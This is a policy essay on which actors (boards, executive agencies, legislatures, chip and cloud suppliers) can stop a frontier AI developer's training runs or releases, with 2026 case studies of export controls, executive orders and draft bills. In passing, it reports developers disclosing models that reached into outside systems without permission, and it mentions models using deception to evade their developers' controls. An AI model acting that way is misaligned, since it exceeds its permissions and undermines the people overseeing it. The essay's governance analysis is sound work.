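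Large investors can own a great deal of a developer and still have little formal say. Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, reports that Amazon owns 14.6% of Anthropic and Google 13.4%, almost entirely without votes. The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* put Dario Amodei's own stake at only about 2%. Seven business partners, Google among them, bought another $26 billion of non-voting shares alongside the listing. (Several of these investors also supply the company's chips or cloud computing, which gives them rights under contract that their shares do not.)

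Investors still have influence because a developer needs their money. Microsoft had no vote at OpenAI in 2023, but its job offer mattered more than any vote could have. At Anthropic, about $70.7 billion of contractual commitments fall due in the twelve months after September 2026. Zinner also reports that the company expected to keep about $117 billion from the listing and the private sale, so it can easily afford a delay of weeks. A delay of years would be much harder to afford, because its total commitments come to roughly $900 billion, nearly all of it for computing and infrastructure. If the board stopped development for that long, the company would still owe most of that money.

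In any case, a board may not disagree much with the executives it could overrule. In Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, Anthropic's core plan is to have AI improve AI, the company will lose to its rivals if it fails at this, and it will not slow down alone in most of the ways it recommends for the industry. Amodei's later decision to delay a training run suggests that the company is somewhat more flexible. But its directors have let the plan go out to investors, so they would have to change their minds before they stopped it.

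### What boards hear, and when

Directors can only overrule decisions they know about. Anthropic's board usually receives a Risk Report only after management has approved it. The board has a safety and risk committee, but in October it had just two members, one of whom was running the drug company Novartis. The trust is entitled to advance notice of certain events, such as the transfer of a sufficiently capable model to someone else. Using a model inside Anthropic does not seem to count as a transfer.

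Boards of large American companies typically meet about once every six or seven weeks. A board on that schedule might have met only once between the start of Claude Mythos Preview's wide internal use and its release to partners. Directors can also meet at short notice, as OpenAI's did in 2023, but someone first has to tell them there is a reason to.

No frontier developer's board is publicly known to have stopped a training run or a release that management wanted. Boards meet in private, so this is weak evidence that it has never happened. Kolter told the Associated Press in November 2025 that his committee could ask OpenAI to delay a release until it had put safeguards in place, but he would not say whether the committee had ever done so. It is unclear whether such a decision would reach the board at Anthropic. Kevin Frazier, a law professor, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit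 requirement in the prospectus that management defer to the board on whether to release a dangerous model.

### Power that leaves no record

Defenders of boards can reply that a board can influence decisions without ever using its veto. The political scientist Carl Friedrich described a "rule of anticipated reactions", by which people adjust their behaviour to what someone with power over them would otherwise do. A chief executive who expects the safety committee to reject a model will fix or postpone it before the committee meets. OpenAI's decision to slow a model in August 2026 could have happened this way, since the company has not said who made it.

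This is a reasonable argument, but a board with no influence would leave the same record. Anticipation restrains a chief executive only if the executive believes the directors would act and would win. At OpenAI, the events of 2023 gave Altman good reason to doubt that directors would win, and gave every later director a reason to consider the staff's reaction before challenging him. The conditions of 2025 may have restored some of the threat. OpenAI's committee could help outsiders judge its influence by publishing how often it has asked for changes before a release, even without naming the models. Anthropic's trust could make its threat more believable by keeping all four of its board seats filled.

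## The view that the executive branch has the last word

A government can do things to a developer that no board can. It can forbid a sale, demand documents and sworn testimony, prosecute executives and, in some emergencies, take over property. OpenAI's staff made their board back down in 2023 by threatening to move to Microsoft, but a federal order can bind Microsoft too. The executive branch, meaning the president and the departments and agencies under him, can act without waiting for a new law.

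People who think the executive branch has the last word expect it to use its powers once AI looks decisive for national security. A system that could disable a country's power grid would matter to a state as much as a major weapon does, and states rarely let private companies decide alone what happens to major weapons.

Some writers expect a new Manhattan Project, in which the US government merges the leading developers into one state programme. Others think officials will get what they want through "soft nationalisation", in which the companies stay in private hands but the government increases its control step by step as its security worries grow. The government might begin with early access to new models and later add resident inspectors, checks on customers, approval for large training runs and directors it chooses. A full takeover would be very expensive, would face long legal fights,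 and might ruin the competition that many officials credit for America's lead.

The soft version has held up well as a forecast. During 2026, US officials blacklisted one developer as a supplier, forced it to take two models offline for almost three weeks, asked a second developer to limit a release, and set up a classified test for new models. But more government control need not mean a slower takeoff. Supporters of this view expect the United States not to hold back American research unless China agrees to hold back its own.

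### Powers that need no new law

*Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a pre-2025 memo from the Institute for Law & AI, concluded that existing law can't support a full licensing system for frontier AI, though several statutes could apply to individual decisions.

The institute ranked the Defense Production Act first. Congress passed this law during the Korean War and has to renew most of it every few years. Section 705 lets the president demand information from companies. President Biden apparently relied on it in 2023 when he ordered companies to report how they trained powerful models, how they protected the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and how the models did on safety tests. This entitled the government to information about training runs as well as releases, until President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

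Section 708 could remove some of the legal obstacles to coordination that Amodei has described. If companies make a voluntary agreement for national defence with the president's approval, they get a legal defence against antitrust suits. The institute thinks such an agreement could cover a joint pause or a limit on how fast training runs grow.

The act's most forceful part, Title I, lets the president require companies to prioritize government contracts and lets him allocate materials, services and facilities. In theory, officials could allocate scarce chips only to developers that meet safety conditions. The institute thinks this is unlikely and calls it an unprecedentedly aggressive use of the act. When it wrote, no administration had used the allocation power since the Cold War. During Covid, officials used the power over contracts to increase production of masks and ventilators, not to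 restrict production.

Emergency law is poorly suited to controlling a training run. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets a president block dealings that involve foreign interests after declaring an emergency over a threat from abroad. A president could therefore use it more easily against a developer's dealings with foreign investors and customers than against the developer's own research. A president who seized a developer without authority from Congress would also face the 1952 Supreme Court ruling that stopped President Truman from taking over steel mills without such authority.

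The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has a different power, which is to investigate unfair or deceptive business practices. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) reports that the agency confirmed the subpoenas in mid-October, in an inquiry it had begun that summer. The agency reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and told Axios that people at other AI companies had received similar demands. Anthropic said the inquiry could bring significant costs and change how it designs its models.

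Subpoenas can reveal facts that companies omit from their published reports, but usually months after the decision. The FTC also needs a harm or a deception to act against. A developer that breaks a published safety promise might give the agency a case, but one that promised little and kept to it probably would not, which gives companies another reason to keep their promises vague.

### Executive Order 14409

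The government's main attempt to see models earlier is Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June 2026. The full text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to set up this procedure:

1. Security agencies build a classified benchmark of AI models' cyber capabilities and set a threshold on it.
2. A developer can ask whether a model it is working on crosses the threshold. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides, after consulting other officials. A model that crosses it is a "covered frontier model".
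3. The developer can give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before it plans to release it to other trusted partners.
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together.

Every step is voluntary for the developer, and the order expressly does not authorize mandatory licensing. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists the resulting gaps: major developers might decline to take part, the criteria might be too narrow, and the review might be too short to find the risks. The order also provided no new funding.

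How voluntary the scheme is in practice is debatable. Ropes & Gray's *Trump’s AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) describes it as voluntary in form but notes that it sets up a lasting system for reviewing models before release. The Next Web goes further and calls it a de facto gate that companies can't publicly evaluate or challenge.

Even if every developer took part, the review would come late. The 30 days end at the first release to partners, and by then the developer's own staff may have been using the model for weeks. For Claude Mythos Preview, a 30-day review would have begun in March, after wide internal use had started. A developer may ask about a model sooner but doesn't have to. The benchmark also measures only cyber capabilities, so a model that greatly sped up AI research would qualify only if its cyber capabilities were also strong enough.

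The secrecy has drawn more public criticism than the timing. Forlini (2026) reports in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that the White House said in August it had no plans to publish the framework, whose details only a select group of companies would know. Protect Democracy, a non-profit, sued for the records. According to Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, the government handed over 132 pages with nearly everything blacked out.

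Hiding the test itself is defensible, because developers could train their models on the questions and adversaries could learn what worries the NSA. The reasons for keeping the procedure, or the qualifications for a trusted partner, secret are much less clear. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) also objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and judges models against it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes. It proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, check the assessments and that the government publish criteria for partners. The extra check would take time, which is a real drawback if the whole window is 30 days.

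### Export controls on a finished model

Ten days after ruling out mandatory licensing, the administration imposed a licence requirement on one company, Anthropic. The company had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. The two share an underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to a few trusted partners. An official told Axios that the administration had tried and failed to get the company to pause the releases (*Scoop*, 2026). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick then sent Amodei a letter that put both models under export controls.

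Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) reports that the directive arrived at 5:21pm on Friday 12 June. The order covered foreign nationals everywhere, including those inside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it shut off both models for all customers that night.

Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* suggests that the directive's most likely legal basis was a 2018 export control law, which lets the Commerce Department tell a company privately, by letter, that it needs a licence for activities that may involve weapons of mass destruction. Officials had often sent such letters about chip sales to China, but never one this broad, and they have not published it. Anthropic complied and negotiated, so the legal argument was not tested.

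The order also barred Anthropic's own foreign employees from using the models. Under export rules, showing a controlled item to a foreign national in the United States can count as an export. Frontier developers employ many foreign researchers, so an order like this could seriously disrupt internal work. But American staff could keep using both models, and the order did not stop Anthropic from training a successor.

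The evidence behind the order seems to have been thin. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who had got Fable 5 to identify some software flaws and, in one case, to write code that exploited a flaw. Anthropic then gave the same exploit task to eight other models, some of them much weaker, and all of them could do it. Anthropic is not a neutral source, but the government has published no evidence to the contrary. Government testers had also spent weeks examining Fable 5's safeguards before the launch, yet the administration acted only after another company's report alarmed it.

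The Commerce Department let selected US organisations back onto Mythos 5 on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. By then Anthropic had trained a classifier that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. It had also promised to give government testers more early access to important new models, staff to work with, and a significant amount of computing power.

In the same month, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small set of approved customers at the government's request, without being ordered to, as Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reports. A request is harder to refuse when a rival has just lost its best models overnight. Defenders of boards describe the same kind of anticipation, but the government's threat was much more believable than a board's.

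### The Pentagon's fight for fewer limits

Months earlier, the government had instead begun pressing Anthropic to remove limits on the use of its models. Anthropic's terms for national security customers prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) follows the dispute through the court's opinion. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, told his department to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. He met Amodei on 24 February and gave him three days to accept. Anthropic refused on 26 February. It said at the time that officials had also threatened to use the Defense Production Act to force it to remove the limits.

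On 3 March Hegseth formally found that using Claude in the department's systems was a significant supply chain risk. Three days later the department ordered its offices to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, by 2 September. Defence contractors could not use Claude for Pentagon work either.

Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had relied on two legal designations. In August a federal judge in San Francisco found one unlawful, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority held that the department had ample support for treating continued use of Claude as a security risk.

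On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes the company's argument that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive. CCIA, an industry association, likewise complains in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling widens what counts as a supply chain risk and leaves contractors uncertain. The petition was still undecided on 20 November, when Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) predicted that the court would probably grant it, citing three major cases since 2018 in which the full court reversed rulings that had favoured the executive.

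The designation has mostly failed to coerce Anthropic so far. The Pentagon could punish the company but did not get the contract term it wanted. The contract was worth $200 million, a tiny fraction of what investors paid for Anthropic's shares in November, while the dispute was unresolved. Losing business with defence contractors must have cost Anthropic more than the contract alone, and a smaller developer might have given in. But a customer's main threat is to stop buying, and Anthropic has enough other customers to survive that.

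On 24 February, the day of Hegseth's meeting, Anthropic opened Mythos Preview to its staff at large. Hegseth was arguing over the terms of use for Claude just as the company's employees were starting to use a much stronger version, and there is no public sign that the two men discussed it.

The dispute is a warning for anyone who wants the government to restrain AI development, because the government wanted to remove safeguards that the developer had chosen. Officials who can order a company to restrict a model may also order it to remove restrictions, and they could do so out of equally sincere concern for national security.

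### The White House Accord

By September several developers had disclosed incidents in which their models reached into outside systems without permission. Trump's response was to gather the companies at the White House on 29 September and sign the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with them. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the signatories as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip designer Nvidia. They agreed that companies training and deploying frontier models should have four layers of control:

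- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and keep it from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator who checks them again
- an independent committee of the board that receives all the reports and makes sure the company fixes the problems

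The accord's first layer applies during training, earlier than Executive Order 14409 does. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it creates no legal requirements. A company that ignored an auditor would face embarrassment and perhaps the president's anger. None of the four layers includes an official who can stop a model, so the companies still make that decision. Several companies already had versions of these controls when the incidents happened.

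The people involved disagreed about what they had signed. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Amodei called it only "a start", while David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, presented it as the companies accepting responsibility for safety. The text leaves open the possibility of turning the four layers into law later.

### China's stronger hand

China's government has more control over its companies than the US government has over American ones. In November 2020, Chinese regulators stopped the financial company Ant Group's $37 billion share listing two days before trading was due to start, and Ant's founder, Jack Ma, later gave up control. Chinese AI executives are unlikely to forget that. Since 2023, companies offering generative AI services that could influence public opinion have also had to pass a security assessment and register their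 algorithms. China would be the clearest case for this section's view if the only question were whether a state could stop a developer.

Yet the 2023 rules don't apply to systems that a company develops and uses without offering them to the public in China. The rules give officials strong control over release but much less over internal use, the same gap as in the United States. Party and state officials can still ask a company what it is doing, and outsiders would rarely hear that they had asked.

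AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) describes China's October 2026 draft export controls on 23 AI technologies, some of which involve models, agents and computing clusters. The draft covers deploying restricted models abroad but exempts technology that is already public. It also exempts access through websites, apps and programming interfaces, the kind of access that the American order of June cut off. The commerce ministry said that most AI technology would stay freely exportable. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) adds that exporters must register the listed technologies in advance until a final list takes effect.

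Both governments have used export law to keep AI away from foreigners, but neither has used it to slow its own developers, and each can cite the other as a reason not to.

### What officials know and what they want

Willingness is the easiest of the four conditions to change. The Trump administration has generally wanted companies to police themselves, and Sacks made sure that Executive Order 14409 avoided licensing. An official said of the June order that Trump "does not want to hurt the industry". Three days after signing Executive Order 14409, Trump issued a memorandum telling security agencies to make the most advanced models broadly available to their own staff, so the government is now eager to use the capabilities it might need to restrain. Still, the same administration pulled two models off the market within days of becoming alarmed, and a serious accident could produce a much harsher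 order just as quickly.

Expertise is hard to acquire quickly. The government has capable testers at the NSA and the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and Anthropic reports that the center's researchers found Fable 5's safeguards extraordinarily strong. If the researchers held that view before 12 June, the officials who sent the letter either did not ask them or overruled them. Testers also depend on developers for access to unreleased models and much of the computing power to test them, so challenging the companies is awkward.

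The most serious weakness in this view is that officials lack information. They could stop Fable 5 overnight because its release was public, but they know much less about the models that Anthropic and OpenAI keep for themselves. A president could partly fix this without Congress by using the Defense Production Act to require reports on training runs again, and could extend the requirement to internal use. But the next president could drop the requirement on the first day in office, as Trump did with Biden's.

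## The view that legislation can create binding decision points

Whoever issues a company policy or executive order can usually withdraw it. Anthropic dropped its unconditional promise to pause, and Trump revoked Biden's reporting rules for training runs. A legislature can reverse a statute too, but it has to vote again. A statute can also require a developer to wait for approval from someone outside the company.

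In September 2026, a coalition that included Consumer Reports, Common Cause and the Future of Life Institute made this case to the leaders of the US Senate. In a letter published by the advocacy group ARI (2026), they complained that voluntary commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to". They asked Congress to have the government set mandatory safety standards, rather than the companies.

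Legislation could also change what companies are willing to do. Within one country, a law that binds every frontier developer at once comes close to meeting Anthropic's condition for pausing, which is that its rivals verifiably pause too.

Proposals for such laws usually draw on aviation regulation. In his June essay, Amodei proposed regulating frontier models the way the Federal Aviation Administration regulates airplanes, with technical tests before release and government authority to block or reverse the release of a model that fails. Most AI laws passed so far are much weaker. They require developers to give officials information but don't let officials refuse anything.

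### State laws that require information

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. It covers companies that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, and its heaviest duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it, publish a report with each new frontier model, and send California summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, which include risks from internal use. They must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it threatens imminent death or serious injury. The law also protects whistleblowers. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue.

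Requiring developers to follow their frameworks makes some voluntary promises enforceable. But developers still write the frameworks themselves, and can weaken them as long as they publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, expects California's choices in implementing the law to matter for AI governance elsewhere in the United States and abroad.

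New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also covers developers with more than $500 million in revenue. They must publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

Illinois's SB 315, a similar law, takes effect on the same day. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), it is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. An auditor can find that a company is breaking its own rules, but cannot halt a training run.

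None of the three laws lets an official stop a model. Amodei, whose company supported all of them, describes them as transparency legislation. He says that in 2023 and 2024 the risks were too unclear for lawmakers to target well, so it made sense to gather evidence first.

California and New York both came close to banning dangerous model releases but settled for requiring reports, partly for political reasons. California's earlier bill, SB 1047, would have prohibited releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that state bills then shifted from liability towards transparency, partly in response to the controversy over SB 1047. The version of RAISE that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 contained a similar prohibition, but the governor negotiated amendments that removed it from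 the final law.

### Europe's power to recall a model

The European Union's AI Act contains a power to stop a model. It puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", and presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses such a risk. Developers must test these models, reduce the risks, secure the models, and report serious incidents without undue delay. The accompanying voluntary code of practice sets reporting deadlines of two to 15 days, depending on the harm. A developer must also notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model meeting the computing threshold, or of learning that it will. Because developers plan their computing power in advance, this notice can fall due before training ends.

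Since 2 August 2026, the Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce these duties. Under Article 93, the Commission can ask a developer to comply, to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. These are formally requests, but a developer that ignores one risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million.

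The European Commission's power to recall a model is a real veto, but it comes late and covers only the European market. Developers do not need the Commission's approval before releasing a model. After a recall, the company still has the weights, so it can keep selling the model elsewhere and use it to build a successor. A developer that dislikes the rules can avoid some of them by not offering its newest model in Europe. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds an emerging consensus among state and international rules on having developers adopt and publish safety frameworks, which falls well short of Europe's recall power.

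### The bills in Congress

Several proposals in Washington, none of which is law, would create a veto. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare the three they consider serious, all of which would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department. The fourth proposal in the table is the ban that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed.

| Proposal | Who could stop what | Status on 5 December 2026 |
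|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | The government could block dangerous models, but would set no binding safety standards | Rep. Lori Trahan's revision of a bill from July |
| MONITOR Act | Developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model | Sen. Adam Schiff announced it on 3 December |
| SAFE AI Act | The Commerce Secretary could block a release, and the government could limit how fast capabilities grow | Discussion draft of 2 December, from two Democrats and a Republican |
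| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Nobody could lawfully build superintelligence | Sanders and Casar introduced it in September |

FRONTIER lets a developer release a model unless an official steps in, while MONITOR makes the developer wait for approval. An overworked regulator would therefore let models through under FRONTIER but hold them up under MONITOR. MONITOR gives officials much firmer control over release, but it also gives companies a stronger reason to complain about delay. Both bills leave the testing to independent verification organisations.

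SAFE would instead place government evaluators inside the companies to test models before both internal and external use. Models would have to meet government standards. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation could also require a developer to stay within limits on the growth of its models' capabilities, or on the inputs used to develop them, and to maintain a specified level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues point out that this would in effect let the center ban fully automated AI research. Neither of the other two bills applies this early in development. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) adds that violations would carry civil penalties.

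The Sanders–Casar bill would leave officials much less discretion. Barrett (2026) reports in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* that it would permanently ban superintelligence and create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence to police the industry. It would also pause advanced AI development and outlaw systems with listed "precursor" traits. Casar has since called a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement a priority for the next Congress.

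Other members of Congress have proposed a bipartisan House bill that would require developers to build a "kill switch" and let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). This would help with a model that was visibly out of control, but would do little about a decision to start training a more dangerous one, because no emergency would exist yet.

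A federal law can also remove protections. The first version of FRONTIER grew out of the Great American AI Act, a draft that could have overridden all three state laws, as DLA Piper warned in *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called that draft the best federal framework yet proposed but judged it worse than nothing as written, because it overrode so much state law. The July FRONTIER bill was narrower. According to the Foundation for American Innovation, it would have overridden new state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosures. A Senate draft covered in Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) again combined a power to block models with an override of state laws. The three bills now under consideration all leave stronger state laws in place.

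It is uncertain whether AI bills will become law. Eleven cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). This Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill it has not passed by then lapses. Democrats will then control both houses, and their leaders want AI legislation, but the White House may be unreceptive, according to Stanton (2026) in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*. Trump can veto a bill, and Congress needs a two-thirds vote in each house to override him.

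### Amodei's five principles

On 30 November, Amodei published an outline of the law he would like Congress to pass. Amodei lists five principles, and each would affect a different decision point:

1. **Risk assessments.** A developer would have to assess a model's risks before making the choice to sell it. The company would still decide.
2. **Testing and auditing.** Outsiders would check the company's assessment. In Amodei's June proposal, their findings could lead the government to block a release.
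3. **Embedded evaluators.** These are outside assessors with employee-like access to a developer's systems, staff and documents. They could learn of an incident, or of a new permission for a model, while the company was still deciding what to do. Someone else would still need the power to step in.
4. **Speed limits.** A developer would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before letting a much stronger model help to build the next one. This would put a decision point between finishing a model and handing research over to it, where companies now often have none.
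5. **Pacing the frontier.** Amodei wants the government to be able to block risky training. That would create a decision point at the start of a training run, or during one.

The outline is considerably more ambitious than Amodei's June proposal, which gave the government power only over deployment. The speed limit is the most novel part. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, notes that Anthropic already runs a 14-day version of it, about a sixth to a quarter of the proposed length. But if testers find something alarming on day 50, the developer can still carry on when the wait ends unless someone has the authority to extend it. A law would also have to settle who decides whether a model is "much stronger" than the last one.

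Amodei still opposes a general pause, which he considers infeasible and undesirable. He thinks that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits are large, and that AI can be built safely.

### The charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture happens when an industry gets its regulator to serve the industry's own interests. Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026) reports that David Sacks used the phrase for Amodei's November plan. The usual charge is that large companies ask for expensive rules because small competitors can't afford to follow them. The timing of Anthropic's call for a pause in June has added to the suspicion. Scientific American observed that the call came days after the company had confidentially filed for its share listing, and that sceptics read such warnings as business strategy. Terry's *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (2026)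 reports that Amodei's proposals have been received coolly outside Anthropic.

Some safety advocates make nearly the opposite complaint, that Anthropic wants rules too weak to constrain it. They cite a confidential draft bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress and Politico published in October. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack, or a model evading its developer's controls. The bill would also let developers pay their own evaluators and would override some state laws.

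Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that this draft is much weaker than FRONTIER and might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is today. The word "imminent" matters a great deal in a gradual takeoff because a model that greatly speeds up AI research may not threaten anyone this month but still lead to a later model that does. In June, Amodei named automated research as one of four risks that could justify blocking a model, but it is missing from the three causes in the draft. Anthropic confirmed the document and called its contents sensible policies that Congress should act on.

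The complaint about small competitors is the weaker of the two, because the state laws place their heaviest duties on companies with more than $500 million in revenue, and most of them don't apply to a start-up. The complaint about weak rules is harder to answer, and the November outline resolves it only in part, because an outline isn't binding. Amodei's speed limit would also disadvantage Anthropic less than it seems to. If a rival three months behind had to wait just as long when it reached the same level, Anthropic would keep its three-month lead. That makes the proposal easier for a leading company to support, but doesn't make it a bad one, since the public would gain the same time for testing whatever Anthropic's motives.

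Congress can reduce the risk of regulatory capture by choosing who does the testing. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) suggests that because there are only about five frontier developers, the government could run the assessments itself, which might be faster and more independent than building a private industry of assessors. It also warns that a pre-release checkpoint binds developers only to the extent that the agency has the staff and tools to keep up. An underfunded agency would soon depend on the companies for expertise, which is how capture often begins.

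### Delay, foreign rivals and old thresholds

Even a good law may take effect too late. Under the SAFE draft, the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately, but most other measures would take 18 months to start. If Congress passed it on the first day of the new session, those measures would begin in July 2028, which is a long wait at the current pace of AI progress. The executive can move faster. A White House body called the SI Force has told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December 2026.

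Congress is not always slow, though. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an essay on LessWrong, points out that FRONTIER went from discussion draft to introduced bill in seven weeks, but introducing a bill is easier than passing one. A better answer to delay is to pass the emergency power first and add the detailed standards later, as SAFE's two starting dates would allow.

Foreign rivals are a harder problem, because a national law cannot make a Chinese laboratory wait. It can only bind competitors at home, such as Elon Musk, who "would never slow down" according to a remark quoted in Scientific American. If American developers were six months ahead and each wait stopped progress completely, one wait of 60 to 90 days would use up a third to a half of that lead, and three would use up all of it. The actual loss should be smaller, because Amodei's speed limit stops only one use of a model and people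 can continue the research without it. He would also keep export controls on chips to protect the lead while the United States seeks a safety agreement with China. So far the two countries have taken steps towards a hotline for reporting incidents, which is useful but falls far short of a shared speed limit.

Thresholds go out of date as well. A threshold based on computing power misses a model that reaches the same ability with less of it, and one based on revenue can miss a well-funded laboratory that sells nothing and keeps its best model private. Definitions can be too narrow or too broad. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* found that the Great American AI Act did not count a model's use of deception to evade its developer's controls as a reportable incident, although the state laws did. Reason, a libertarian magazine, argues in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence'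 Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026) that the Sanders–Casar bill would outlaw systems people already use.

Lawmakers can let someone else update the details. The European Commission can change its computing threshold without a new act, and California's Department of Technology must recommend changes to SB 53's definitions every year. In a comment on FRONTIER carried by Capitol Releases, Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, says he prefers a competitive market of independent verifiers to fixed rules. These arrangements all give more discretion to whoever does the updating, and officials can use it badly, as they seem to have done with Fable 5 in June. Amodei would therefore limit any power to block a model to named risks and add protections against political favouritism. But Congress will need to vote again sooner if it makes that list of risks narrower.

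## The view that chip and cloud suppliers can stop a developer

A supplier can stop a developer just by refusing to supply it, whereas a board or regulator has to make people obey an order. Training and running frontier models takes enormous numbers of specialised chips. A few firms make those chips, and developers often rent them in data centres someone else owns. If the suppliers refuse, or a government makes them refuse, the work stops whether or not the developer agrees.

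Sastry, Heim and colleagues made the standard version of this argument in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). AI development needs data, algorithms and compute, and they think compute is the easiest to control. Large data centres are easy to detect because they use so much power. Whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it. Officials can count chips and measure their speed. Very few firms can make the best chips. Data and algorithms are much harder to contain, because anyone can copy them once they are public. The US government, for example, tried to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s and failed.

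Ownership of compute has become more concentrated since early 2024, when Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 63% of the world's AI compute. By the end of 2025 they owned 71%, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks computing power. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Epoch AI's *Topic Overview* (2026) notes that demand for AI chips still exceeds supply, so a developer that lost its main supplier would struggle to find another quickly.

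### From lithography machines to the cloud

The supply chain starts with lithography machines, which use light to print circuits on silicon. The most advanced chips need extreme ultraviolet machines, and Sastry and colleagues identified only one maker, the Dutch company ASML. The Dutch government has kept these machines out of China since 2019 by withholding export licences. But a developer might not feel the loss of a shipment for more than a year, because a factory needs months to install a machine and more months to make chips with it, and the chips must then be installed in a data centre. ASML could disrupt chip production sooner by refusing to maintain the machines it has already sold, and Bloomberg reported in 2024 that it could disable them remotely. Even then, it would only prevent new chips from being made. ASML's monopoly may not last either, since Reuters reported in December 2025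 that Chinese engineers had built a prototype extreme ultraviolet machine, though it had not yet produced working chips.

The next company in the chain is TSMC, the Taiwanese firm that makes most of the world's advanced AI chips. An advanced chip takes roughly three months to make, so a refusal by TSMC would affect data centres within a few months. In May 2020 the United States changed its export rules to stop TSMC from making chips for the Chinese company Huawei without a licence. TSMC took no new orders from Huawei and stopped shipping to it that September. Huawei relied partly on its stockpile, and in 2023 it launched a phone with an advanced processor made in China. The cut-off hurt Huawei badly for about three years, but the company continued to design chips.

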